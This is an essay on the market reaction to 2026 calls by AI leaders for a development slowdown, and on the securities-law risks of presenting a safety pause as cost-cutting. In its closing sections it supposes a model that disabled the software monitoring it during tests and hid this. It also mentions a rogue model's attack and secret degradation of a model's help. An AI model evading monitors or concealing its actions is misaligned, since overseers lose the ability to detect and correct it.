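OpenAI's Sam Altman posted that he agreed and that his company would admit evaluators too. *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Elon Musk also agreed. None of them announced plans to stop training any models. By 23 September, Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released two, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数日内跌2%* (2026).

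### Trading on 14 September

Chip makers' shares fell as soon as trading opened. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, was down 6% after 11 minutes, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点* (2026). Late that morning it was still down almost 6%, and Nvidia had lost more than 3%, according to Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). But some of Nvidia's largest customers had gained, with Alphabet up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%. Amazon was down about 1.6%.

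Those were morning prices, and the market as a whole recovered a good deal by the afternoon. The Nasdaq Composite closed down 0.6%, after falling 1.3% in the morning. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 closed down 0.5%, although more of its stocks rose than fell. Chip makers stayed down, with Nvidia closing 3.4% lower. APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) gives losses of 7.1% to 9.7% for Arm, Marvell and the equipment maker Applied Materials.

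Alphabet and Meta probably kept their gains. They are the largest members of the S&P 500's communication services sector, which closed up 2.79% while the technology sector fell 1.67%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). The communication services gain doesn't reflect Microsoft or Amazon, which belong to other sectors.

Oracle was a clear exception among the hyperscalers. Its shares fell as much as 6.1% in early trading before recovering to a loss of about 4%, as 21世纪经济报道's *美股半导体、存储芯片、光通信重挫，美光跌超7%，英伟达跌超3%* (2026) reports, although it was also in the news for laying off staff. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo, but Altman had also just said that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027.

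Software companies made some of the day's biggest gains. Autodesk rose 7.8% and Intuit 5.5%, after earlier falls caused by fears that AI would take their customers. The security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta rose 12% to 14%, presumably because Amodei had warned about AI cyberattacks.

### Why a slowdown might help the biggest spenders

Gil Luria, who leads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, offered Roytburg an explanation for the split between chip makers and their customers. He said Microsoft, Amazon and Google would have to keep building data centres to meet demand if AI kept improving exponentially. If progress slowed, they could stop building and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep rising while their capital spending fell, but Nvidia and neoclouds such as CoreWeave would lose business.

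Suppose a company generates 100 a year in operating cash and spends 110 on capex. If it stops adding capacity and spends only 30 a year on replacing old equipment, its free cash flow rises from minus 10 to 70, and its suppliers lose 80 a year in orders. Luria compared this to Amazon, which built fewer warehouses after the pandemic, kept using the ones it had, and saw its cash flow surge.

Tesla's and CoreWeave's shares fell when the companies forecast lower spending while their rivals were still building. As Luria described the choice, AI developers can either all race or all agree to slow down. Shareholders who would punish one company for holding back might therefore be glad if all of them did. This is the most encouraging interpretation of the day's trading for anyone who wants a pause.

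Luria doubted that a slowdown was coming, because no developer had announced a moratorium on training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he said.

His explanation also fits some companies better than others. Oracle should have gained from lower spending, but it relies on outside money and has built much of its capacity for OpenAI, so its shareholders may have worried more about losing a customer. Amazon is harder to explain. Investors might have worried because it rents computing power to Anthropic and owns part of the company, but Google does both too.

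### Other explanations

Dan Ives, a technology analyst, didn't think AI spending was in danger. He expected Meta, software companies and other developers to use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. He also said that China was not slowing down. Roytburg notes that the Chinese developer Z.ai had raised another $5 billion that weekend.

Meta's shares may have risen because investors expected the company to save money, as Luria's view implies, or to gain ground on its rivals, probably by spending more, as Ives's view implies. These explanations have opposite implications for AI development, and we can't tell from Meta's share price which one investors had in mind. Nvidia's share price is more informative, because if most investors had agreed with Ives, they would have had little reason to sell shares in chip makers.

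Erik Kratz of the investment firm Arena Private Wealth thought safety rules could even lead to more building. He told Reuters, in *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026), that a credible safety framework "makes the long-duration capex easier to underwrite". For example, a lender might see a 2% chance each year that an AI disaster leads the government to shut a data centre, and expect to lose half its money if that happened. It would need an extra percentage point of interest to cover that risk, or $100 million a year on a $10 billion loan. Rules that halved the chance of a shutdown would save the borrower $50 million a year.

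If Kratz is right, investors could welcome Amodei's evaluators without wanting any slowdown at all. He said the real risk was "regulatory overreaction".

Several others also separated the pace of AI research from the amount of infrastructure being built. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS told APA that the calls were a significant new risk for chip makers, but he didn't expect a massive slowdown, because the leading developers had only recently started large infrastructure projects. *AI开发放缓=资本开支见顶*, by 李, quotes Billy Leung of the fund company Global X, who thought that if new capabilities arrived a little more slowly while customers kept adopting AI, companies could concentrate on earning money from what they had built. Charu Chanana of Saxo Markets, also quoted there, attributed the sell-off to chip shares being so expensive that even a possible delay was enough to make investors take profits.

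Chuck Carlson, who runs Horizon Investment Services, told Reuters that once OpenAI and Anthropic go public, their shareholders "are going to be demanding of them to continue to grow". Anthropic's founders can outvote these shareholders, but a slowdown might make the shares much less attractive by the time the company next needs to sell some.

### Burry's accusation

Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 American housing crash, wrote that the safety warnings might be hype meant to conceal a real and uncontrolled slowdown in the industry's growth, according to 李. 金融界's *AI巨头呼吁慢节奏* (2026) adds that he called the proposal to slow AI development self-serving because it could hold back fast-growing rivals and protect the current leaders. He also thought that talk of danger kept investors interested while companies prepared to go public. He argued that large language models are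 not artificial general intelligence, so no AI needed slowing down.

The evidence that growth was slowing is weak, since revenue at both Anthropic and Google Cloud was rising very quickly. Burry's point about general intelligence also doesn't address Amodei's main worry, since agents can break into computers without matching people at everything.

AI shares fell after Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, and Altman announced a delay to OpenAI's share sale the same weekend. If the two were trying to excite investors, they did not succeed at first. Warnings about powerful AI could still help sell shares in the long run, because they imply that the product is powerful.

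Burry's most convincing point is that a slowdown would favor established companies. Amodei wrote that coordination would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A shared limit on the pace of development would protect today's leaders from being overtaken, whatever their motives for proposing it. But Amodei's only unilateral promise, to admit evaluators, doesn't hold back any competitor.

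### What one day of trading can show

Investors had several other worries on 14 September. Oil came close to $110 a barrel because of the fighting in the Middle East. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which affects borrowing costs throughout the economy, briefly reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years. Traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates two days later, according to Xinhua.

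These worries make the fall in the overall market almost useless as evidence about AI, but the differences between companies are more useful. Expensive oil and higher interest rates can explain why shares fell, and perhaps why technology shares fell more than others, but they can't easily explain why investors sold Nvidia and bought Alphabet and Autodesk. So at least some investors were probably betting on a slowdown in AI.

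It is much harder to tell how investors would feel about an actual slowdown, because a share price combines how likely they think an event is with how much they think it would matter. If investors thought a slowdown would halve the value of chip companies, a 6% fall in share prices would mean they had raised its probability by 12 percentage points. If they thought it would cut that value by only 20%, the same fall would mean a rise of 30 points.

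By the same arithmetic, if the probability of a slowdown rose by 12 percentage points, Alphabet's gain of almost 2% would imply that investors expected a slowdown to make the company about 16% more valuable. But this assumes that nothing else moved Alphabet's shares that morning, and a 2% change is quite ordinary.

Investors also had to guess what a slowdown would involve. Amodei had not said how much slower progress should be, when the limits would begin or how long they would last. His plan needed the government's help, and President Trump rejected it that Monday, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Some investors may have expected a voluntary delay of a few months, while others feared strict regulation or thought chip shares had risen too far. Reuters reported that the chip index was still up nearly 60% for the year after Monday's losses.

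### The following weeks

Shares fell again on Tuesday, with the Nasdaq Composite losing 0.84%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributes the decline to the expected rise in interest rates. 界面新闻's *美股收盘* (2026) reports that the chip index gained 3.14% on Thursday. The recovery continued the next week.

By the morning of 23 September the chip index stood at 12,433, about 5% higher than before Amodei's essay, despite falling 2% that day. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite also closed above their pre-essay levels, according to 21世纪经济报道's *谷歌市值一夜跌近9400亿元，美股存储芯片下挫，金银油集体拉升* (2026). Alphabet, which had risen on 14 September, lost well over $100 billion in value on the same day as the chip index's 2% fall.

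Over that whole week investors reversed their earlier trades. Holloway (2026), in *The Weekly Close*, reports that chip and AI shares surged while software shares sank. The simplest explanation is that investors had stopped expecting a slowdown. New models were appearing, and nobody had cancelled any large orders. The fall in software shares fits less well with another possible explanation, that investors had decided a slowdown would not hurt chip makers. Slower AI would still have given software companies time to adapt, so their shares should have kept more of their gains.

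Shares fell again on 28 September. *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI* (Dittman, 2026) attributes the fall to the US-Iran war and an attack on the United Nations by a rogue OpenAI model. Such an attack could hurt AI shares by making regulation more likely, but because the war was in the news the same day, nobody can tell how much the attack contributed.

In October the chip index fell much further than it had after Amodei's call. It reached 13,218 on 6 October and then fell for eight trading days in a row, losing 15.7%, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). That returned it almost exactly to its level on the morning of 14 September. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026) reports that investors were this time concerned with the cost of financing AI. Chip shares had recovered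 completely from the call for a slowdown before this fall, so the index's level in mid-October does not show that the call did lasting damage.

Carlson had told Reuters that he would worry if companies started cancelling orders and data centres. The hyperscalers' October results gave him little reason to worry, because the companies kept building. Investors therefore never had to react to an actual slowdown.

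Investors paid a record sum for shares in Anthropic's public offering in November, but this does not show that they approved of its chief executive's call for the industry to slow down. The company planned to expand rapidly and its chief executive opposed a pause, so investors could easily have bought the shares because they expected fast growth.

### Which investors would gain from a pause

The trading of 14 September showed that investors in AI have different interests. Whether they would profit from a pause depends on which companies they own shares in and how many developers take part. The table gives the most likely effects, assuming that companies stop training more capable models but keep selling the ones they have.

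| Shareholders of | If one developer pauses | If all developers pause |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Lose if their own company pauses, may gain if a rival does | Probably gain at first, if capex falls |
| AI suppliers | Lose little, because others want the chips | Lose orders |
| Specialist AI developers | Lose if their own company pauses, gain if a rival does | Could gain or lose |
| Everything, through an index fund | Gains and losses mostly cancel out | Could gain or lose |

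Hyperscalers have the most to gain if everyone pauses, for the reason Luria gave. They could still lose some of that gain, as Google and Amazon would if Anthropic became less valuable or needed less computing. A hyperscaler that paused alone would also save money, but it might lose customers to companies with better models.

AI suppliers, the companies that sell chips, memory, power equipment and construction for data centres, would probably lose little if a single developer paused. Computing power was scarce throughout 2026, so a rival would probably take the unused chips. A pause by all developers would be much worse for suppliers. James Humphries of Mindset Wealth Management told Reuters that their share prices had left "virtually zero margin of error" for a speed limit. They would still sell chips for running existing models, so they might lose less than they would if data-centre construction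 stopped completely.

For shareholders of Anthropic or OpenAI, the worst outcome would be for their company to pause alone, since it would still have to pay most of its bills while its customers moved to better models. If every developer paused, the leaders could cut their research costs without falling behind. But the pause might still let competitors with weaker models improve until they reached the same limit. Those competitors could then offer much the same product for less, and the leaders would lose the advantage that lets them charge high prices. People who bought the shares for their future growth would probably be disappointed in both cases.

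Index funds own the hyperscalers and most of their suppliers, but not yet OpenAI. On 14 September, someone with $1,000 in an S&P 500 fund lost about $5, because gains in other companies offset much of the fall in chip shares. If one developer paused, an index fund investor would lose money on that company and make money on its rivals.

Wasteful spending also looks less wasteful to investors who own both the hyperscalers and their suppliers. A hyperscaler's shareholders lose $2 billion on a $10 billion data centre that brings in only $8 billion. But if $5 billion of the price is profit for chip makers and other suppliers, an investor who owns the hyperscaler and all its suppliers is $3 billion better off. An index investor may therefore have less reason to demand cost discipline than someone who owns only the hyperscaler.

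Competition can reverse this result. If $4 billion of the data centre's income comes from customers who would otherwise have paid another company in the fund, the same investor ends up $1 billion worse off. A pause by everyone could then be profitable, because the fund's companies would stop spending money to take customers from one another.

Index investors also own much of the rest of the economy. They would lose more than most from the kind of cyberattack Amodei fears, which would hurt banks, shops and manufacturers as well as AI companies. But they would miss out if a pause delayed AI that would make those businesses more productive. A saver who thought the danger outweighed the benefit would have no easy way to act on that view through the fund.

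## Giving financial prudence as the public reason for a safety pause

Many shareholders who might welcome a pause would do so because it saved money. AI company leaders who wanted to pause training for safety reasons might therefore be tempted to present the pause as a way to cut costs. No AI developer has admitted to doing this, but one that had done it would be unlikely to say so.

### Reasons to cite money

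Shareholders hear financial arguments every quarter and know how to check them. A finance chief who says the next model would cost $10 billion and earn back $8 billion gives them figures they can dispute. If she says the model deceived its testers, she asks them to judge something most of them know little about. Some will suspect, as Burry did in September, that the warning is a kind of advertising.

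By giving a financial reason for a pause, a company also avoids saying that its models are dangerous. A company that calls its newest model unsafe must expect questions about the older models its customers already use, and a lawyer suing over harm from an older model could quote the announcement. Rivals might also learn from an announcement that a model can break into most computers, because it shows them that they could build a similar one. They would learn nothing about AI from news of a budget cut.

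A company can save money without its rivals' agreement, which most AI leaders have made a condition of slowing down for safety. Acting alone also avoids the risk of breaking antitrust law that competitors take when they agree to limit production. People who dismiss warnings of catastrophe can still support spending less.

These advantages may be smaller than they look. Tesla's and CoreWeave's shares fell when the companies forecast lower spending, so investors might not reward the announcement. A developer with long contracts for computing power might also save very little by pausing.

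### Reasons to avoid a financial explanation

If a company says it is pausing to save money when that is not the real reason, it misleads everyone who relies on the announcement. Investors use the announcement to value the shares, employees to decide whether to stay, and customers to plan which models they will use next year.

The financial reason for a pause can also stop applying while the danger remains. Suppose a developer loses $10 billion a year and says it will stop training larger models until it breaks even. If the pause saves $15 billion a year and customers stay, the company makes a $5 billion profit in the first year. Its stated reason for pausing is then gone, even if nobody has fixed the model. The leaders must resume training or admit to a reason they hadn't disclosed. Conversely, if engineers fix the model in three months while the company is still losing money, the leaders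 will struggle to explain why they are training again.

A company that pauses and says it is short of money gives rivals no safety reason to pause too. They may see a chance to win its customers, hire its researchers and rent the chips it gives up. Lenders and suppliers may ask for stricter terms, which would make a financially healthy company poorer. A safety announcement could also encourage rivals to try to overtake the company. But if it includes evidence of a fault in the company's models, rivals have a reason to check their own for the same fault, since frontier developers use broadly similar methods.

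Regulators and others who could prepare for the risk would learn nothing about it from a financial explanation. When Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it offered access to organisations that maintain important software so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them. If Anthropic had presented the restriction as a budget decision, nobody would have known from the announcement to start looking for those flaws.

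California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, limits how much a company can hide. It requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, regardless of what they tell the public. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models. Courts have not decided whether a financial explanation that never mentions risk could break that rule.

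Finally, a company's real reason for pausing might become public. Its researchers, directors and any outside evaluators working inside it would know the reason, and one of them could reveal it. Internal documents can also leak by accident. In March 2026 a badly configured publishing system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model* (2026). If the real reason for a pause came out, people would have grounds to doubt the pausing company's next safety report as well as its next budget.

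### False pretexts and true second reasons

Leaders who want to pause for safety may also want the savings. If they weighed the savings in their decision, then saving money is a real second reason rather than a pretext, even though it would not have persuaded them by itself.

Suppose a board expects a pause to lose the company $8 billion of business, save $5 billion of spending and prevent harm that the directors value at $6 billion. Neither benefit alone justifies the loss, but together they come to $11 billion, so a statement that mentions only one of them misrepresents the decision. If the directors value the harm at $20 billion instead, safety alone justifies the pause, and the $5 billion is an added benefit. If the company's contracts prevent it from saving anything, it would be false to cite savings as a reason.

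The company's records can help tell these cases apart. A finance chief's calculation is good evidence that money mattered if the directors read it before they voted, but not if the press office requested it afterwards. Outsiders can also ask what would happen if an investor offered to pay for the training. A board that was pausing to save money would have to consider the offer seriously. If the board would refuse because the model was dangerous, the company should not present the pause as a way to save money.

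### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Critics and supporters of Anthropic have already had this kind of argument, though over a limited release rather than a pause in training. Anthropic said it was restricting Mythos Preview because of what the model could do, but some outsiders suspected that the company could not afford to let everyone use it.

The same leak in March had revealed the model before Anthropic was ready to announce it. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was being deliberate about the release because of "the strength of its capabilities". The Decoder reports that the leaked drafts described the model as far ahead of any other in hacking ability, but also as "very expensive for us to serve". Anthropic planned to make it "much more efficient before any general release".

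On 7 April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) announced that the company would not make Mythos Preview generally available, "largely due to" the model's hacking skills. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to a footnote, the decision did not stem from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention the cost of running the model, although "largely" allows for other reasons.

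The company said publicly that it first needed better safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to test them on a less risky model. Willison, an independent software developer who quotes the statement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the security risks were credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

The suspicion about cost was reasonable too. The Information reported that Anthropic's annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and that its products had become less reliable because it had too few servers. According to AI Directory, the security expert Bruce Schneier told the Financial Times that Anthropic might lack the computing power to share Mythos more widely. He still considered the broader danger from AI-assisted hacking real. Anthropic had not published all the test results behind its warning,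 which made the warning hard for outsiders to check.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the decision to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI initially withheld that model, saying people could use it to produce disinformation and spam, and the publicity helped make the model famous. Much stronger models later became ordinary products. This is a reason to be wary of such warnings, but finding flaws in operating systems is a more specific danger than producing plausible text, and experts can test it.

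Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the system card. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, as saying that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards. Nolan also notes that the release came just over a week after the company had filed confidentially to go public. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the new model's price was about half that of the Preview, so it was probably cheaper to run. Because better safeguards and lower costs arrived together, we can't tell from the release date which of them Anthropic had been waiting for.

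On the day it released Fable, Anthropic also offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model without Fable's restrictions on subjects such as hacking and biology, at the same price but only to vetted partners. A shortage of computers can't explain why the public could use one version and not the other. So at least by June, Anthropic was restricting access for safety reasons. In April, cost may have been a real second reason.

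In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson accepts that the cautious release may have been justified, but points out how often Anthropic's safety measures also help its business. For example, Anthropic began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, saying this would help stop people getting round its safeguards. It said it would not train on the data, but Thompson thinks it eventually will because the data is so valuable. Anthropic also planned to make Fable secretly worse at helping people build frontier models, because it feared speeding up AI development elsewhere. After complaints, it agreed to pass such requests openly to an older model.

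Thompson thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their safety reasons, and he calls the fit between those reasons and the company's commercial interests "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". If he is right, leaders can honestly give one reason while another influences them more than they realise. A company that paused for safety but said it was saving money could not defend itself as sincere in this way, because its leaders would know that safety was what had persuaded them.

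### Virginia Bankshares and Omnicare

US securities law generally doesn't require a company to disclose its reasons for a decision, but a company that gives a false reason can be held liable. The main provision is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, adopted under a 1934 law. The rule prohibits untrue statements of material fact, and omissions of material fact that make a statement misleading, in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors who sue must also show, among other things, that the speaker intended to deceive them or was reckless, and that the deception caused them a loss.

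In *Virginia Bankshares, Inc. v. Sandberg* (1991), the Supreme Court considered a claim that a bank's directors had lied about their reasons for backing a merger. The directors had asked minority shareholders to support the merger at $42 a share, which they described as a high value and a fair price. Sandberg, a shareholder, said the directors didn't believe this and had backed the merger to keep their seats on the board. A jury found that her shares had been worth $60 each.

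The Court held that a statement of reasons can be a false statement of fact, since directors either acted for the reason they gave or did not. But it added that a shareholder cannot win by proving a hidden motive alone. The statement must also mislead people about its subject, which in that case was the value of the shares. Sandberg lost anyway, because the parent company owned 85% of the bank and could complete the merger without the minority shareholders' votes.

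The extra condition is crucial for a company that pauses for safety but says it is pausing to save money. If the pause does save money, the company's lawyers can argue that the statement was accurate about its subject and concealed only a motive. Investors can answer that the statement also misled them about the model, because they took it to mean that training had been going well. It is unclear which argument would win. *Virginia Bankshares* concerned the documents that companies send to shareholders before a vote, and lower courts have had to work out how far its reasoning applies elsewhere.

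Adding "we believe" to an explanation offers only limited protection. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug makers, and pension funds sued. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong.

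The Court also described how an opinion can break the law. As the law firm Cohen Milstein explains, a statement of opinion always asserts that the speaker holds the opinion. It can also assert other facts, so "We believe the next model is a poor investment because demand is falling" is false if demand is rising. An opinion can also mislead by omission if its basis is not what a reasonable investor would assume. A company could have this problem if it calls training uneconomic when its own analysts have just predicted a large profit.

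Still, the Court said that a company need not mention every fact that weighs against its opinion. Leaders who cared more about safety might still lawfully say "We believe lower spending is in shareholders' interests," provided they believed it and had looked at the figures. *Omnicare* concerned registration statements, the documents companies use to offer shares to the public, but lower courts have also applied its reasoning in cases under Rule 10b-5.

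### Macquarie and the difference between silence and half-truths

A half-truth is a statement that misleads because it leaves out a fact needed to understand it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions, where a company says nothing on a subject.

Macquarie owned storage tanks for a type of fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. International rules adopted in 2016 limited the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% from 2020, but Macquarie's public offering documents did not discuss them. When the company announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, partly because of the declining market for that oil, its shares fell about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued, relying partly on Item 303, an SEC rule that requires listed companies to describe known trends and uncertainties that are likely to have a material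 effect on their results.

The Court ruled that investors cannot sue under this part of Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, even if another rule required the company to speak. It gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake. If he tells his parents he had dessert, he has told a half-truth, but if he says nothing, he has made a pure omission. In October 2024 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit allowed Moab's claims about half-truths to continue and dismissed those about pure omissions.

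So a company that paused and said nothing would be safer from this kind of lawsuit than one that gave money as its only reason. "We are pausing to control costs" could be a half-truth if the company paused because a model attacked its own monitoring system. But the Supreme Court declined to say when a statement becomes misleading as a half-truth, so it is unclear how much a company must add once it mentions savings.

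Staying silent about safety also carries legal risk. The SEC can still act against a listed company that breaks Item 303, and a safety problem serious enough to delay a major model might well be an uncertainty that the company has to describe. Registration statements are subject to a stricter law, which makes a company liable for leaving out required facts. Executives also hold calls with analysts, and the law firm Labaton points out that investors may depend on analysts to ask pointed questions and draw out statements that investors can use in court. If an analyst asks whether safety played any part in the pause, the finance chief can decline to answer, but denying it would be legally risky.

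### Forecasts and risk warnings

Congress gave companies extra protection for forward-looking statements in 1995 so that they would not be afraid to publish forecasts. An investor generally can't win a lawsuit over a protected forecast if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The protection covers projected capital spending and management's plans, but it doesn't prevent the SEC from acting.

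"We expect the pause to save $3 billion this year" is a forecast. "We stopped training because of the cost" describes a decision the company has already made, so the legal protection for forecasts probably doesn't cover it. But the law also protects statements of management's objectives, and lawyers could argue that saving money was one. Courts have sometimes read the protection broadly. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), a federal appeals court protected Tesla's statements that it was on track to meet a production goal, even though they partly described the present.

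A general warning may not protect a company that already knows about the danger. If an AI developer has stopped training because a model behaved in harmful ways, telling investors that its models might one day do so could itself be misleading. In 2023 an appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when the misuse had already occurred. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in 2024 but dismissed it without deciding the question.

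### Private companies

Rule 10b-5 applies to private companies too, because the law behind it covers fraud in the purchase or sale of "any security", whether or not the security trades on an exchange. In 2018 the SEC accused Theranos, a private blood-testing company, of deceiving investors who had given it more than $700 million. If OpenAI sold shares to new backers after giving a false reason for a pause, those backers could sue under the same rule as Microsoft's shareholders.

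Private companies have some practical advantages over listed ones. They don't publish quarterly reports under Item 303 or hold public calls with analysts, so they can stay silent more easily. Their investors usually have to show that they personally relied on a false statement, whereas shareholders in a large listed company can often argue that the statement affected the market price, and thus everyone who traded.

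On the other hand, the 1995 protection for forecasts doesn't cover private companies or initial public offerings. Private backers can also negotiate directly for a contract in which the company promises that it has disclosed all major problems. OpenAI hopes to be ready for a public offering in 2027, so if it paused before then, it would have to consider whether its explanation would still look honest when compared with its registration statement.

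### Three draft announcements

A hypothetical listed AI developer finds that its newest model switched off the software monitoring it during tests and then hid what it had done. The board stops all training of larger models for at least six months, which will save $3 billion. The finance chief had recommended this saving before the tests, but the directors had refused. They took the saving into account when they voted to pause, but would not have paused for the money alone. The company's staff write three drafts of the public announcement.

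The draft that gives a financial reason reads, "We are pausing the training of larger models for six months to bring our spending into line with revenue. We expect to save about $3 billion."

The draft with both reasons reads: "We are pausing the training of larger models because our newest model disabled its monitoring during tests and hid that it had done so. We will resume when outside evaluators confirm that we have fixed the problem, but no sooner than six months from now. We also expect to save about $3 billion. The board considered this saving, but would not have paused for it alone."

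The safety draft is the same as the one with both reasons, but without the last two sentences.

| | Only financial | Both reasons | Only safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Hides the decisive reason | Accurate and complete | Gives the decisive reason but omits the saving |
| Legal risk | Highest under securities law, as a possible half-truth | Lowest under securities law, but admits a danger | Low if the company reports the saving elsewhere, but admits a danger |
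| Durability | Lasts until finances improve | Lasts until the model passes its tests | Lasts until the model passes its tests |
| Likely market response | Uncertain at first, with a second fall if the truth comes out | Probably a fall, which the saving may soften | Probably the largest immediate fall |
| Effect on rivals | An opportunity to overtake | A reason to test their models, and an example of a saving | A reason to test their models |

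The financial draft sounds the most harmless, and every figure in it may be correct, but the directors had already turned down this saving when the finance chief offered it. Their minutes would show that something else had changed their minds, which is the evidence investors would look for in a lawsuit.

Hiding the safety reason might not even protect the share price. Suppose the financial draft lowers the price by 5% and either of the other drafts lowers it by 15%. If discovery of the hidden reason would take off another 25% of the original price, concealment is worse for shareholders on average whenever the chance of discovery exceeds 40%. This calculation leaves out damages. If investors overpaid by $20 a share for 50 million shares before the truth came out, they could claim up to $1 billion.

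The safety draft is honest about why the board acted, but it leaves out the $3 billion of savings. Rule 10b-5 protects sellers as well as buyers, so a shareholder who sold in alarm might complain about the omission. The company could easily avoid this by updating its spending forecast the same day. The draft would be more troublesome if it described the pause as a financial sacrifice.

Both drafts that mention safety could cause legal trouble outside securities law, because customers harmed by an older model might cite them. They would also give competitors some idea of what the new model can do. But regulators would know what had gone wrong and could ask other developers whether they had seen the same problem.

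If the company mentions the saving, rivals could tell their customers that it had run out of money and was calling the pause a safety measure, as some people suspected with Mythos Preview. But investors will notice $3 billion missing from the accounts anyway, and they are more likely to believe the company if it told them first. The draft also ranks the two reasons and makes the restart depend on outside evaluators, so shareholders can't demand that training resume just because cash flow has improved. This draft is the best of the three for a company in this position. If the saving had been trivial, or the directors had never considered it, the safety draft would be better.

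Sometimes the company can't describe the danger yet, perhaps because attackers could use the details before anyone had fixed the affected software. It would still do better to announce the pause, say that it isn't ready to explain all its reasons, and brief regulators in private than to cite financial prudence. Analysts would guess at the reasons, and some would guess correctly, but the company would not have to retract anything later.
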